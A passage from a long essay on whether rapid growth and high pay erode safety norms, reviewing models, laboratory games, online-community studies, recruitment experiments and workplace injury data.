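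The managers of the doubling group could try to teach better or to hire people who already hold the norm. Raising L from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts M only to 0.60, while raising s from 0.3 to 0.7 lifts it to 0.79. This makes teaching look feeble, but mainly because M describes the group on the day the recruits arrive, when more than half of its members have had no training at all. Even perfect training would give only 0.62 on that day. A year later, just before the next intake, the order is reversed:

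| Group | When recruits arrive | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 5% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Doubles | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Doubles, with better training (L = 0.9) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Doubles, with better recruits (s = 0.7) | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Which column matters more depends on how soon recruits do dangerous work. If they handle live anthrax in their first week, the group needs people who already know how. If they spend their first year in training, as Rickover's did, the second column is a better guide to the risk.

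The model understates how much fast growth erodes norms in one respect, because it treats L as fixed. Growth makes mentors scarce, so L will probably fall as f rises. If the shortage cut L to 0.2 in the doubling group, M would settle at 0.40.

### When people learn only from each other

Training in this model moves everyone towards 1, as if a complete copy of the norm existed outside the group, in a manual or an instructor's perfect memory. Many unwritten norms have no such copy, and people learn them from whoever is around.

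If everyone instead moves part of the way towards the group's average, M, people above it come down as people below it go up, and M stays the same. Only arrivals can then change M, so it drifts towards s at any rate of growth, and faster growth makes it drift faster. The gap between M and s halves in about four and a half years when newcomers make up 14% of the group, and in less than a year when they make up 55%.

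Veterans who never lower their own standards slow the drift but can't stop it. Even if each recruit makes up 90% of the difference between s and the existing average, which most people would call good teaching, each intake still ends up with slightly lower standards than the one before. The gap between the group's average and s then halves in about 12 years in the doubling group and about 49 years in the slow-growing one.

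This is a reason to formalise norms even when there are enough mentors. A written standard stays the same while the people around it change, so a group can check its practice against the standard. This works only for the parts of the norm that someone has managed to write down.

How much employers train is also a choice, which may depend on what other employers do. *Training and Turnover in Organizations*, by Glance, Hogg and Huberman, models an industry in which managers decide whether to train by weighing the cost against the benefit and watching how many other firms train. Workers then decide how much to contribute, based on what they expect from their colleagues. In the model, a small rise in the rate of training could set off explosive growth in productivity, and chance partly determined how the industry developed. The model covers output rather than safety, but if safety training works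 similarly, a field's L might jump from low to high, or the reverse, after a fairly small change in what most firms do.

### Harrison and Carroll's simulations

The organisation scholars Harrison and Carroll built a much richer model of the same problem. They set it out in a 1991 paper, *Keeping the Faith*, and developed it in a 2006 book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*. Their computer simulations follow individual employees, each with a score, C, for how fully they have taken on the culture that management wants. Three processes change the mix of scores:

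- Hiring brings in people whose average score depends on how selective the organisation is.
- Socialisation moves the scores of people who are already there.
- Turnover removes people, and those who fit in badly are more likely to go.

LaPlante (2006), in an article for Stanford's business school, lists the main factors that a user of the model can vary: the growth rate, the selectivity of hiring, the type and amount of socialisation, the turnover rate, and "alienation", the degree to which people who don't fit in choose to leave.

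Socialisation comes from managers, through training courses and bonuses for example, and from colleagues. In simplified form, the change in a person's score is

change in C = a(1 − C) + b(A − C)

where A is the average score of the group, a is the strength of management's influence and b is the strength of colleagues' influence. If everyone is equally open to influence, the b terms add up to zero across the group. Colleagues then make the group more uniform without making its culture any stronger, and only managers, hiring and departures can move the average. It is the same result as in the small model, and it fits the survey by Beus and colleagues, in which sites with longer-serving staff agreed more about safety but did not have clearly better scores.

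Harrison and Carroll found that the simulated cultures stabilised even when the organisation grew rapidly and many people left. They also found stronger cultures in shrinking organisations. An organisation that hires nobody has no untrained recruits, its remaining members have had longer to absorb the culture, and most of the people who fitted in worst have left. This matches the small model, in which M rises to 1 if f is zero.

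Under growth, the culture reached a stable level instead of unravelling, but that level was lower than in decline. People can therefore cite this work to argue either that growth is harmless or that it is harmful. Both findings can hold because a stable culture can still be weak. Managers of the doubling group that settles at 0.50 could survey it every year, get the same score each time and conclude that hiring had done no damage.

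Real companies also seem to have stable cultures, both strong and weak. *Set in Stone*, a study of a large panel of firms, found that those with strong cultures tended to keep them over the following decade and those with weak cultures tended to stay weak. Most of the variation was explained by lasting differences between firms, which the study attributes to conditions around each firm's founding. These findings fit the simulations, but they would also fit if growth had no effect. The study also covers corporate culture in general, and a company can be consistently devoted to its customers while being careless about safety.

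The result about decline needs even more caution. Real organisations seldom shrink only by halting recruitment while the remaining members settle in. At NASA, Boeing and the Silicon Valley firms that abandoned their founders' model, the people who left may have held the norm more firmly than those who stayed, the opposite of the simulation's assumption.

The simulation also works the same way whatever norms the culture contains. LaPlante reports that hiring selectivity, socialisation by managers and alienation had the strongest effects in simulated mergers, and that one way to unify a merged company is to let people know they don't fit in, so that they leave. Carroll warned that this finding rests on the assumptions of a theoretical model and that other options might be more attractive. This approach could also weaken safety, because if managers want speed, the people who fit in worst, and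 so are pushed to leave, are those who keep asking for another test.

### Growing a group in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether real people behave like the ones in such models. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a paper from 2006, used a game in which a group does only as well as its least careful member. Each player secretly picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. In dollars, a player earns

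0.20 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anyone picked) − 0.10 × (the player's own number)

Everyone earns 90 cents if all players pick 7, and 30 cents if all pick 1. A player who picks 7 when somebody else has picked 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody gains by putting in less effort than the others, so the only reason to pick a low number is fear that someone else will.

That fear grows with the size of the group. If each player has a 10% chance of picking low, the chance that nobody does is 81% in a pair but only 28% in a group of 12. In earlier experiments, 86% of pairs had reached the best outcome by the fifth round, while in all 14 groups of eight or more, somebody was picking 1 by then. Some large groups clearly do keep demanding norms of this kind despite these results, and Weber's explanation was that most large groups start small.

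To test this he ran five control sessions in which 12 students played together from the start, and 12 sessions in which two students played alone for several rounds before others joined, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12. Everyone knew the timetable. In nine of the growing sessions the future entrants sat in the room and saw the lowest number from every round. In the other three they waited elsewhere and came in without knowing what had happened. These are the lowest choices in the fourth round that each group played with all 12 members:

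| Type of session | Lowest choice in each session |
|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew from 2, entrants saw the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew from 2, entrants did not see it | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups with informed entrants stayed at 7 as they grew from two players to 12, which no large group in the earlier experiments had done. Another stayed at 5 until the final rounds. But three of the nine had collapsed to 1 by the time they reached full size, so even slow growth with informed newcomers failed about as often as it fully succeeded. The lowest choice in a growing group fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls coincided with someone new joining.

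The statistical support is weaker than it may appear from the table. When each student's choice is treated as a separate observation, the informed groups did significantly better than both of the others. But Weber acknowledged that students in a session react to one another, so their choices are not independent. When he compared whole sessions instead, using one-tailed tests, the p-value was just under 0.1 against the controls and 0.07 against the uninformed groups. Weber called this comparison extremely conservative, but it is the appropriate one. With nine informed sessions against five or three in the other groups, it could have detected only a very large effect.

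### What the newcomers had to know

All three groups with uninformed entrants started with a pair that reached 7, but fell to 1 by the time they had eight members. In each session, at least six of the ten entrants picked a number below 7 the first time they played. They did so because they didn't know about the norm, not because they objected to it, and they would have earned more by keeping it.

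The existing players had a problem too, because they knew that the entrants didn't know. Weber's theoretical model treats this as a rise in uncertainty for everybody. After each round, a player's next choice is roughly

(1 − β) × own last choice + β × the group's lowest choice + a random error

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The errors shrink as people gain experience together, and a newcomer who has seen the history doesn't interrupt this. A newcomer who hasn't seen it makes the errors larger again for the whole group. Weber proved two results from these assumptions. A group that starts small and adds only informed people will tend to do better than one that starts at full size, and one that adds informed people slowly will tend to do better than one that adds them quickly.

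The main experiment compared growing groups only with groups that started large. All the growing groups followed similar slow timetables, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when informed people arrive all at once. In a small follow-up with four sessions, a student acting as manager decided how fast to add people. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the lowest choice in their groups fell. Two started again, added people more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest choices were 6 and 7. People in charge of growth may not realise that its speed matters until it has done some damage, and outside a laboratory they can seldom start again.

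In one of the main sessions, the lowest choice fell by 1 as the group grew, and several players came to expect this and lowered their own choices whenever somebody was due to join. Weber had not planned this. In one of the sessions with a manager, all 12 players ended up following a more elaborate rule, in which effort fell every time the group grew and rose by exactly 1 every time it didn't. If members of a field come to believe that growth always lowers standards, they may start to lower their own in advance, which will make the belief look correct.

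### Fast and slow entry

Weber's game leaves out the usual temptation to be careless. Skipping a safety check normally saves time, even if every colleague does the check properly. *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) uses a game that includes this temptation and also varies the speed of growth directly.

The researchers divided 252 students in Zurich into groups of six. In each of 36 rounds, every player received 20 tokens and could keep them or put some into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied and shared equally. In a group of six they doubled the pot, so a player got back only a third of each token he or she put in. A selfish player would therefore keep everything, though all six would earn twice as much if everyone contributed everything. The multiplier was smaller in smaller groups, so growth benefited a group as long as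 people kept contributing.

After each group of six had played one round together, its two most generous members became a pair and the other four formed a separate group. They played apart for ten rounds, in which the pairs contributed an average of 15.9 tokens each and the groups of four only 5.4. The four then joined the pair. In 14 of the groups of six, all four players moved at once, making up two-thirds of the merged group. In another 14, one player moved every second round. Everyone could see the past averages of both groups.

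| Average contribution, out of 20 | Fast entry | Slow entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair, rounds 7–11 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| Original pair, after learning the plan, rounds 12–14 | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| All six together, rounds 21–26 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| All six together, rounds 27–36 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Slow entry left contributions about 70% higher once everyone had joined. The difference was marginally significant in rounds 21 to 26 (p = 0.07) and significant in the last ten (p = 0.04), this time with each group of six counted as one observation. Some of the gap arose by chance before the researchers announced any plan, but the gap remained after adjusting for this. The fast groups had also been together longer, but that does not fully explain the gap, because they averaged only 6.0 in their first six rounds as a full group.

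The second row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the dilution view. Players in the fast-entry pairs cut their contributions as soon as they heard that four people were coming, before any newcomer had arrived. Most of the difference between the two sets of original players appeared at this point and persisted. The newcomers also contributed less after fast entry (4.8 tokens, compared with 8.9 after slow entry), so both groups were responsible for the lower contributions.

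Even with slow entry, the newcomers did not fully adopt the original pair's norm. If all six people had kept contributing what they gave in rounds 7 to 11, the slow groups would have averaged about 9.2 and the fast groups about 7.0. The slow groups actually averaged 9.7, close to that estimate, while the fast groups fell below theirs. Slow growth therefore seems to have prevented the extra loss from people expecting the worst of one another, but the merged group was still far less cooperative than the original pair.

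Contributions also kept falling after slow entry. They usually decline in games of this kind even when nobody joins, and the experiment had no comparison group of pairs that stayed pairs to the end, so it can't show how much of the later decline was due to growth.

Players' beliefs about whether others will contribute are the most likely explanation for the effect of speed. Many people in such games are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. The researchers simulated the experiment 1,000 times using preferences and beliefs that an earlier study had measured in 140 people. Slow entry did better in 579 runs and worse in 355, and the advantage was more consistent when the simulated players changed their beliefs slowly. The effect is modest and fairly fragile, since it depends on newcomers arriving gradually enough for everyone to keep expecting others to contribute.

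### Letting members decide who comes in

In a third version of the experiment, members of the growing group voted each round on how many people to admit. They first admitted people at about the same pace as in the slow-entry version, then mostly stopped. The average final size was 4.3, the most common was three, and only three of the 14 groups reached six. The groups that stopped at three contributed 15.4 tokens each, compared with 2.8 in those that admitted everyone. But the small groups had been more cooperative to begin with, so part of the difference came from which groups chose to grow.

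The most recent entrants were the most opposed to growth, voting to admit more people 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the original members. Average earnings were close to those under fast entry, because the cooperative groups stayed too small to benefit from the larger multiplier. Ranehill and colleagues concluded that members may be too cautious about growth. Whether that applies to safety depends on what the extra people would do. A laboratory that refuses to expand loses some research, which may be worth it to keep its standards, but a hospital that refuses to hire nurses may put its patients at risk.

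A group can also control who enters instead of how many. In *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups*, Salmon and Weber used a coordination game again, this time letting people move from a badly performing group into a good one. In some sessions anyone could move. In others, only one person could move per round, or only people who passed an entry exam could. Both restrictions kept the good group working well, but for different reasons. In the small model, a limit on numbers lowers f and an exam probably raises s, and Rickover's interviews did something like both.

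### Eternal September

Online communities complement these games because they have taken in huge numbers of people without an experimenter controlling the flow. The best-known story comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that dates from around 1980. Most of its users were at universities and research institutions. New students got access every September and broke the unwritten rules until regulars corrected them, which usually took a few weeks. From 1993, commercial providers such as America Online let their customers in. Newcomers then arrived all year round, and the regulars, who never caught up, named the period Eternal September.

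The story closely matches the dilution view. Under the old pattern, f was high once a year, and L then had eleven months to take effect. But most of the evidence is the regulars' recollections, and they had the same reasons as Slater and his fellow physicists to remember the early days fondly. Nobody measured how well people behaved on Usenet before and after the change.

Reddit, a site made up of forums with volunteer moderators, later provided something closer to a test. It used to subscribe new users automatically to a list of default forums, so a forum added to the list suddenly received many people who had not sought it out. For *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed members of one such forum, NoSleep, where people post horror stories and readers must treat every story as true. A newcomer could easily ruin this by asking whether the events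 really happened. The members reported that the forum had come through the surge without serious trouble. Kiene and colleagues credited well-coordinated moderators, regulars who felt responsible for the forum and helped enforce its rules, and software that caught many violations.

People who stay in a forum are likely to think well of it, so interviews with them may miss the damage. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) instead analysed more than 45 million comments from ten Reddit forums before and after each became a default. Users' votes on posts dipped at first but soon recovered, in some cases to higher levels than before. Complaints about low quality did not become more common, and the forums' language did not become more like the rest of Reddit's. Forums with strong moderation did better.

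This is probably the best evidence that a community can absorb a sudden influx and keep its character, and it counts against the strongest versions of the dilution view. Votes are an imperfect measure because newcomers vote too, and they may approve of posts the regulars would have hated. Complaints may also stay rare if the people who would have complained have left. The evidence on language is less open to these objections. But Reddit's managers chose which forums to promote and probably avoided badly run ones, so the results may not apply to a community with weak moderators.

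### What Wikipedia's rules did to its newcomers

Wikipedia took a similar approach on a much larger scale, but with a different drawback. As the English-language edition grew rapidly in the mid-2000s, its editors wrote more detailed policies and built software to detect and reverse bad edits. The number of active editors peaked in 2007 and then began a long decline.

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, asked whether Wikipedia was losing editors because its recruits had got worse. They sampled newcomers from different years and judged whether each newcomer's first edits were made in good faith. The share of well-meaning newcomers had stayed roughly the same since about 2006, but other editors were rejecting more of their work, often with automated tools. Newcomers whose first contributions were rejected were less likely to stay.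 The written rules had also become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

So formalisation protected the encyclopedia's quality but drove away many people who might have become experienced editors. In the small model, this would look like a success at first, because fewer newcomers lower f and raise M. The harm comes later, when veterans leave and fewer people can replace them. The study can't prove that rejection caused people to leave, since those whose edits were rejected may already have been less committed, but the timing and the pattern across years make rejection the most plausible explanation.

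A field that does dangerous work might accept turning beginners away. This seems wasteful for an encyclopedia, which loses little from a clumsy edit that somebody reverses a minute later, but a nuclear submarine has better reasons to be strict. Resistance to changing the rules is more troubling for safety, because the field loses the benefit that aircraft carriers seemed to get from young officers who questioned standard procedures.

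### From games and forums to safety work

Norms are easier to pass on in the games than in real safety work, partly because players learned the group's result after every round and knew within minutes if somebody had let them down. A laboratory may go years without an accident whether everyone follows the rules or half the staff ignore them. Recruits there resemble the entrants whom Weber kept outside the room, since they can see that nothing has gone wrong but not which precautions prevented it. Forums also give quick feedback, and a moderator can undo most of the harm from a bad post by deleting it.

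In other ways the games make norms harder to pass on than they are in real workplaces. Weber's players could not talk, and neither experiment let anyone train newcomers, praise good conduct or dismiss persistent offenders. Workplaces rely on all of these. The players were also students who were playing for a few dollars or francs and would probably never meet again. People may take far more care when a mistake could kill a colleague.

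Rounds also can't be converted into months, so although adding one person every second round was slow enough to help in Zurich, a company can't infer from this whether growing by 30% a year is safe. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size. So is the finding that veterans may lower their standards before newcomers arrive, because it depends on expectations that people in any workplace could form. A closer test would give groups a task in which skipping a check saves time every round but causes a serious loss only about once in fifty rounds. Researchers could then vary how fast people join and whether anyone tells newcomers about earlier losses.

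## Does high pay attract people who care less about others?

Good teaching and slow growth can protect a norm only if newcomers are willing to learn it. According to the selection view, high pay attracts people who are less willing. Economists have mostly tested a related claim, that higher pay attracts people who care less about others. They advertise the same job on different terms in different places and compare who applies.

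### When higher pay attracts more committed people

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for 167 of its most marginalised municipalities. The agents would find out which public services were missing and work with the authorities to supply them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. Each of 106 recruitment sites advertised a monthly salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos, chosen at random. The 2,254 applicants then took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and public service motivation, meaning the desire to serve the public.

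The higher salary attracted more able people. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test than those the lower salary attracted, and had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job. They also scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on public service motivation. This difference is small, but the selection view predicts that they would score lower.

A model in the same paper shows how this could happen. A person applies, roughly, if the salary plus the value they put on public service is at least what they could earn elsewhere. In the earlier example of a field with 100 potential recruits, everyone could earn $150,000 elsewhere, so at low pay only the most committed came. Suppose instead that committed people are also more employable, and that each person could earn $50,000 plus twice the value they put on the cause. The average alternative is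 still $150,000, but the effect of pay is reversed:

| The field's pay | Number who join | Average value put on the cause if everyone has the same alternative | Average value if committed people have better alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | 20 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| $110,000 | 60 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $150,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

In the last column, low pay keeps out the committed people because they would give up too much. This reversal happens only if outside earnings rise by more than a dollar for every extra dollar of commitment, which is a strong condition. Dal Bó and colleagues present the reversal as a contrasting case that fits their data, not as a general rule.

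Their other measures of motivation were mixed. About 60% of applicants at the low-wage sites said they had done charity work in the past year, compared with 51% at the high-wage sites. Volunteering was about equally common at both, and scores on integrity tests did not differ. Applicants for better-paid jobs also have more reason to exaggerate their public spirit. The applicants signed an honour code, and the researchers saw no sign of exaggeration in the pattern of answers, but attitudes are hard to verify. The safest reading is that raising pay by a third did not clearly harm applicants' motivation, and may not have improved it either.

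### What a high salary tells applicants

Unlike the Mexican experiment, a recruitment experiment in Uganda did find this harm. The charity BRAC was recruiting community health promoters, who combined health work with selling. According to J-PAL, a research centre that summarises such experiments, promoters worked about 15 hours a week and earned between almost nothing and about $59 a month. Because the range was so wide, researchers could vary what candidates expected to earn.

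*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) describes a recruitment experiment covering 4,863 potential applicants. Higher expected earnings brought in 36% more applications but discouraged the people with the strongest concern for others. Those people also tended to stay longer and perform better once hired.

In a separate experiment with 6,845 women, those who heard about higher earnings thought the job did less good for the community. This helps explain the result, since a committed candidate who wanted the money might still turn down the better-paid job if the pay made her think the work did less good. This effect differs from crowding out, which affects people who already do the job.

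Pay should matter less as a signal when candidates already know what a job involves. The Ugandan promoters had to both sell and give health advice, so a candidate could reasonably wonder which mattered more to the employer. If this explanation is right, an employer who raises pay could limit the damage by giving candidates convincing evidence of what the work achieves.

### Applicants and the people who get hired

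A less committed pool of applicants does little harm if the employer hires the right people from it. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, tested this in Zambia, where the government was creating the post of community health assistant to visit households in remote rural areas. In half of the 48 participating districts, recruitment posters said "boost your career" and mentioned the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, the posters asked whether people wanted to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned pay, so the experiment tested the effect of career prospects, not salaries.

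The researchers questioned 1,585 applicants on the day of their interviews. Applicants who had seen the career poster had better school exam results, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Prosociality, or concern for others, was a score that combined wanting to stay in the community with feeling closely identified with it. A local panel then chose two people for each health post:

| Average prosociality score | Career poster | Community poster |
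|---|---|---|
| All interviewed applicants | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Two per post, picked at random (median of 1,000 draws) | 2.46 | 2.54 |
| Two per post, picked by the panels | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The gap in the first row is in the direction the selection view predicts, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). It disappears among the people the panels chose, even though the panels gave much more weight to exam results than to prosociality. Ranking in the top three applicants for exam results raised a person's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for prosociality.

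Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that someone with good alternatives will apply for a village health post only if she cares a lot about the village. The ablest applicants were therefore about equally committed whichever poster they had seen. The career poster seemed to attract less committed people mainly among weaker candidates, whom the panels rarely hired. The data fit this explanation but are too imprecise to confirm it. The panels also had a smaller gap to close than the first row suggests. About half of the gap disappears when two applicants are picked at random from each post, probably because posts with many applicants count for more in the overall average.

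All the recruits trained together for a year and received the same information about careers, so later differences in their work should mostly reflect who had joined. Those who had responded to the career poster made 29% more household visits over 18 months (about 413 each, compared with 319). In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. These large benefits suggest that an employer who keeps rewards low to attract devoted people may end up with much less able staff.

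The training also offers some evidence on whether recruits' motives converge. On arrival, each recruit divided 50 beans among cards that described the benefits of the job, and the career-poster group put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the community-poster group did. Nearly two years later the groups gave similar answers, mainly because the community-poster group now put 27% more weight on careers and 15% less on serving the community. Its members had only just learned about the career prospects, so their view of the job may have changed more than their values. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that ambitious newcomers will adopt their colleagues' ideals.

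In a more recent experiment with agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found less benefit from changing recruitment. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* reports "no good news" on recruitment, but financial incentives and community monitoring did matter and caused only limited crowding out.

### Who goes into finance

Village health workers are very different from highly paid engineers. Finance workers are a closer match because their work is well paid and technical, and customers often cannot judge whether it has been done properly. For the working paper *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (2020), Gill, Heinz and colleagues measured the behaviour of 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt in 2013 and later traced 221 of them to their first permanent jobs.

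The students played a trust game in pairs. One player received €8 and could send any whole number of euros to the other. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Students who later took jobs in finance had returned 14.8% of the tripled money on average, compared with 22.7% for the rest. At those rates, a player who sent all €8 would have got back about €3.55 from a future finance worker and €5.45 from another student, losing money in both cases.

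Working in finance probably did not cause the difference. When Gill and colleagues excluded everyone who had worked or interned in the industry by 2013, the gap grew to about 12 percentage points. It also remained when they adjusted for age, gender and reasoning ability. The published version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, likewise concludes that students eager to work in finance behave in a less trustworthy way.

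Employers did not screen out the less trustworthy students. Of the 83 students who had been keenest on finance, the 46 who started their careers there had returned 11.7%, and the 37 who went elsewhere had returned 20.8%. Banks may have preferred the less trustworthy candidates, perhaps without knowing it. But some of the 37 probably changed their minds about finance, in which case the students' own choices could explain some of the difference.

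It is less clear whether pay attracted them. The students who entered finance rated income as more important in a job (6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.5), and they scored no higher on the reasoning test. These results look like the outcome that proponents of the selection view worry about, in which an industry attracts people who care less about others but are no more able. But students who went into consulting, which also tends to pay graduates well, were not significantly less trustworthy than those in other industries. Only about 27 students went into consulting, so the study could have missed a small gap, although they did differ significantly from the finance group. High pay may matter less than what people think an industry rewards.

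### Does banking change bankers?

The students' behaviour suggests that finance attracts less trustworthy people, but a well-known experiment suggests that the job makes people behave worse. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. They asked some about their work and others about their leisure, then had everyone toss coins in private and report the results. Participants could earn up to $200 by lying. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could see whether a group reported more winning tosses than would be expected by chance.

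The employees who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, while those who had been thinking about banking reported winning 58.2%, according to Discover's *Bankers' Bad Behavior Is Driven by Workplace Culture*. Honest reports would average 50%, which implies that the banking group lied about roughly one in six of their losing tosses. The same kind of reminder had no such effect on 133 employees in other industries.

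Maréchal told Scientific American that the key question was whether the culture makes bank employees more dishonest or whether more dishonest people choose banking. The honest answers in the leisure group count against the second explanation. But they don't contradict the Frankfurt results, because someone who keeps money in a trust game may be ungenerous but hasn't lied or broken a rule.

Later evidence weakened the case for a harmful banking culture. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 from a bank in Asia, as Inverse reported, and found no significant effect in either sample.

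The new samples may have been skewed, because banks that expect to do badly in a test of honesty have an obvious reason to refuse. The team approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. So the original result may hold for some banks and not others, and Cohn and colleagues warned against applying it to the whole industry.

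### Why the results differ

The effect of pay seems to depend partly on whether it also attracts abler people. Higher pay attracted abler recruits in Mexico, as did the career poster in Zambia, and neither clearly reduced recruits' concern for others. In Frankfurt, the finance group was no abler than the rest. If abler candidates also tend to be more committed, low pay may deter people with both qualities.

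The effect on the workforce also depends on how selective hiring is. Mexico filled its posts by lottery among applicants with adequate intelligence scores, so any loss of motivation in the applicant pool would have carried over to the workforce. The Zambian panels could choose two people from about nine candidates at each health post. A fast-growing field may not have that choice. If the panels had needed seven or eight people per post, they would have had to hire many of the weaker candidates, and among those the career poster seemed to attract less committed people. Rapid hiring could therefore turn a harmless change in the applicant pool into a real change in the workforce, even if pay stayed the same.

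The reputation of the work may explain much of the rest. In Denmark, Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that students who cheated less in a laboratory task were more interested in public service. In India, Hanna and Wang (2017) found that students who cheated were keener on government jobs. Gill and colleagues, who describe both studies, suggest that institutions explain the difference. Students probably see government work as a chance to serve in Denmark but as a chance to profit in India. Neither study followed the students into jobs. Gill and colleagues also cite a study in which applicants to the German police were more trusting and trustworthy than high school students of a similar age.

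These field experiments are also limited as evidence about rich industries because none of them raised an already high salary to a very high one. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and just over half of the qualified Zambians had done no paid work in the past year. In such places, a decent salary may let committed people afford to serve. Raising an already high salary would not remove a financial barrier, but it could still attract people who mainly want to be rich.

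### Generosity and caution

These studies measured generosity, honesty or public spirit, not care about technical risk. An engineer may check a valve thoroughly out of self-interest, because she works next to it, or skip the check out of generosity, to help a colleague finish on time. The tests might be better at predicting whether someone would hide a fault from customers than whether they would notice it.

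Some of the less prominent results concern traits closer to caution. The higher Mexican salary attracted people who were slightly more conscientious, by about 0.13 standard deviations, which seems good for safety. It also attracted people less prone to anxiety, which is usually an advantage at work, although a laboratory may benefit from having some people who worry. In Frankfurt, the students most interested in finance rated their willingness to take risks at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the least interested. But the students who took finance jobs did not differ significantly from the others (5.6 compared with 5.2).

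Higher pay may also raise the average level of care in a field while making accidents more likely, for example if it brings in nine careful people and one reckless one. In many dangerous jobs, as in Weber's coordination game, the least careful person determines the result for everyone.

A direct test would be to advertise the same laboratory job at two salaries, then give the recruits a task in which a warning appears just before a deadline. Researchers could see who stops work, who reports the warning and who carries on. To separate attitude from skill, they would need to make sure everyone understood what the warning meant.

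## Do accidents rise when a workforce grows fast?

Accident records cover far more people than any recruitment experiment, and they concern physical danger instead of generosity or honesty. They rarely show why somebody skipped a check, but they do show that new workers get hurt much more often than experienced ones.

### The first month in a job

The best-known figures come from *Trial by fire* (Breslin and Smith, 2006), a study of workers' compensation claims in Ontario for injuries that made people miss work. In 2000, workers in their first month were about four times as likely to make such a claim as those who had been in the job for more than a year.

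New workers still had more claims after Breslin and Smith adjusted for age, sex, occupation and industry. This adjustment matters because people who often change jobs may end up in more dangerous ones, which could produce such a gap by itself. The study also included only workers making their first claim, because an old injury might make a new one more likely, according to IWH (2009), a briefing from the researchers' own Institute for Work & Health. Time in the job mattered more for older workers than for younger ones, so youthful recklessness is unlikely to be the main explanation.

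IWH's *Study finds persistence of higher injury risk for new workers* describes a ten-year follow-up in which Ontario's claim rates generally fell but new workers remained at higher risk. In a later review, four of six reasonably sound studies of sudden injuries found a significantly higher risk in the first year, and two did not. IWH still maintains that the risk is three times higher in the first month.

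The gap may reflect a lack of practice rather than a lack of care. But Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013) point out in *Job tenure and work injuries* that many newly hired Italians have already done the same work in the same sector, sometimes for the same company.

Still, growth will raise injury rates even if nobody becomes less careful. Suppose people in their first year have twice the injury rate of everyone else. A workforce that doubles in a year, and so is 55% newcomers, will then have an overall injury rate about 36% higher than one that grows by 5% and is 14% newcomers. New organisations may also raise the rate, as Stinchcombe's liability of newness suggests. *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* cites research by Tompa and Fang in which Ontario firms had injury rates 13% higher in their first two years.

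### Why injuries rise in booms

Recorded injuries also tend to rise when the economy does well. Firms hire inexperienced people, existing staff work longer and faster, and managers may bring old machines back into use. Workers may also report injuries that they would have kept quiet about in a slump for fear of losing their jobs. But a profitable firm can afford better equipment, and several studies of individual firms have found worse safety where money is short.

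*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses data from American metal mines from 1983 to 2015 to find out which effect is stronger. World markets set metal prices, and no American mine is big enough to move them. The price of aluminium fell around 1990, for example, because Russia needed hard currency and sold large amounts abroad. Price changes therefore come from outside the mines and alter how much mine operators want to produce. The researchers matched the prices of 16 metals to the quarterly reports that every mine must send to the safety regulator.

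Their estimates imply these changes one quarter after a 10% rise in the price of a mine's metal:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of workers | +2.3% |
| Hours worked | +3.3% |
| Injuries and illnesses | +1.4% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | +1.5% |
| Injuries to people with under six months at the mine | +1.5% |
| Injuries to people with more than six months at the mine | about +0.5% |
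| Safety violations found at routine inspections | +1.3% |

Injuries too serious to hide also became more common, so better reporting doesn't explain the increase. Charles and colleagues conclude that high prices make safety more expensive, because an hour of training or maintenance costs more in lost output.

However, if hours rise by 3.3% and injuries by only 1.4%, injuries per hour should fall, not rise. The mismatch probably comes from how the researchers handled mines with no injuries in a quarter. They added a small amount to each figure so that they could take logarithms, which makes the percentages unreliable. Other methods gave similar results for the number of injuries, but the rise in the rate remains somewhat doubtful.

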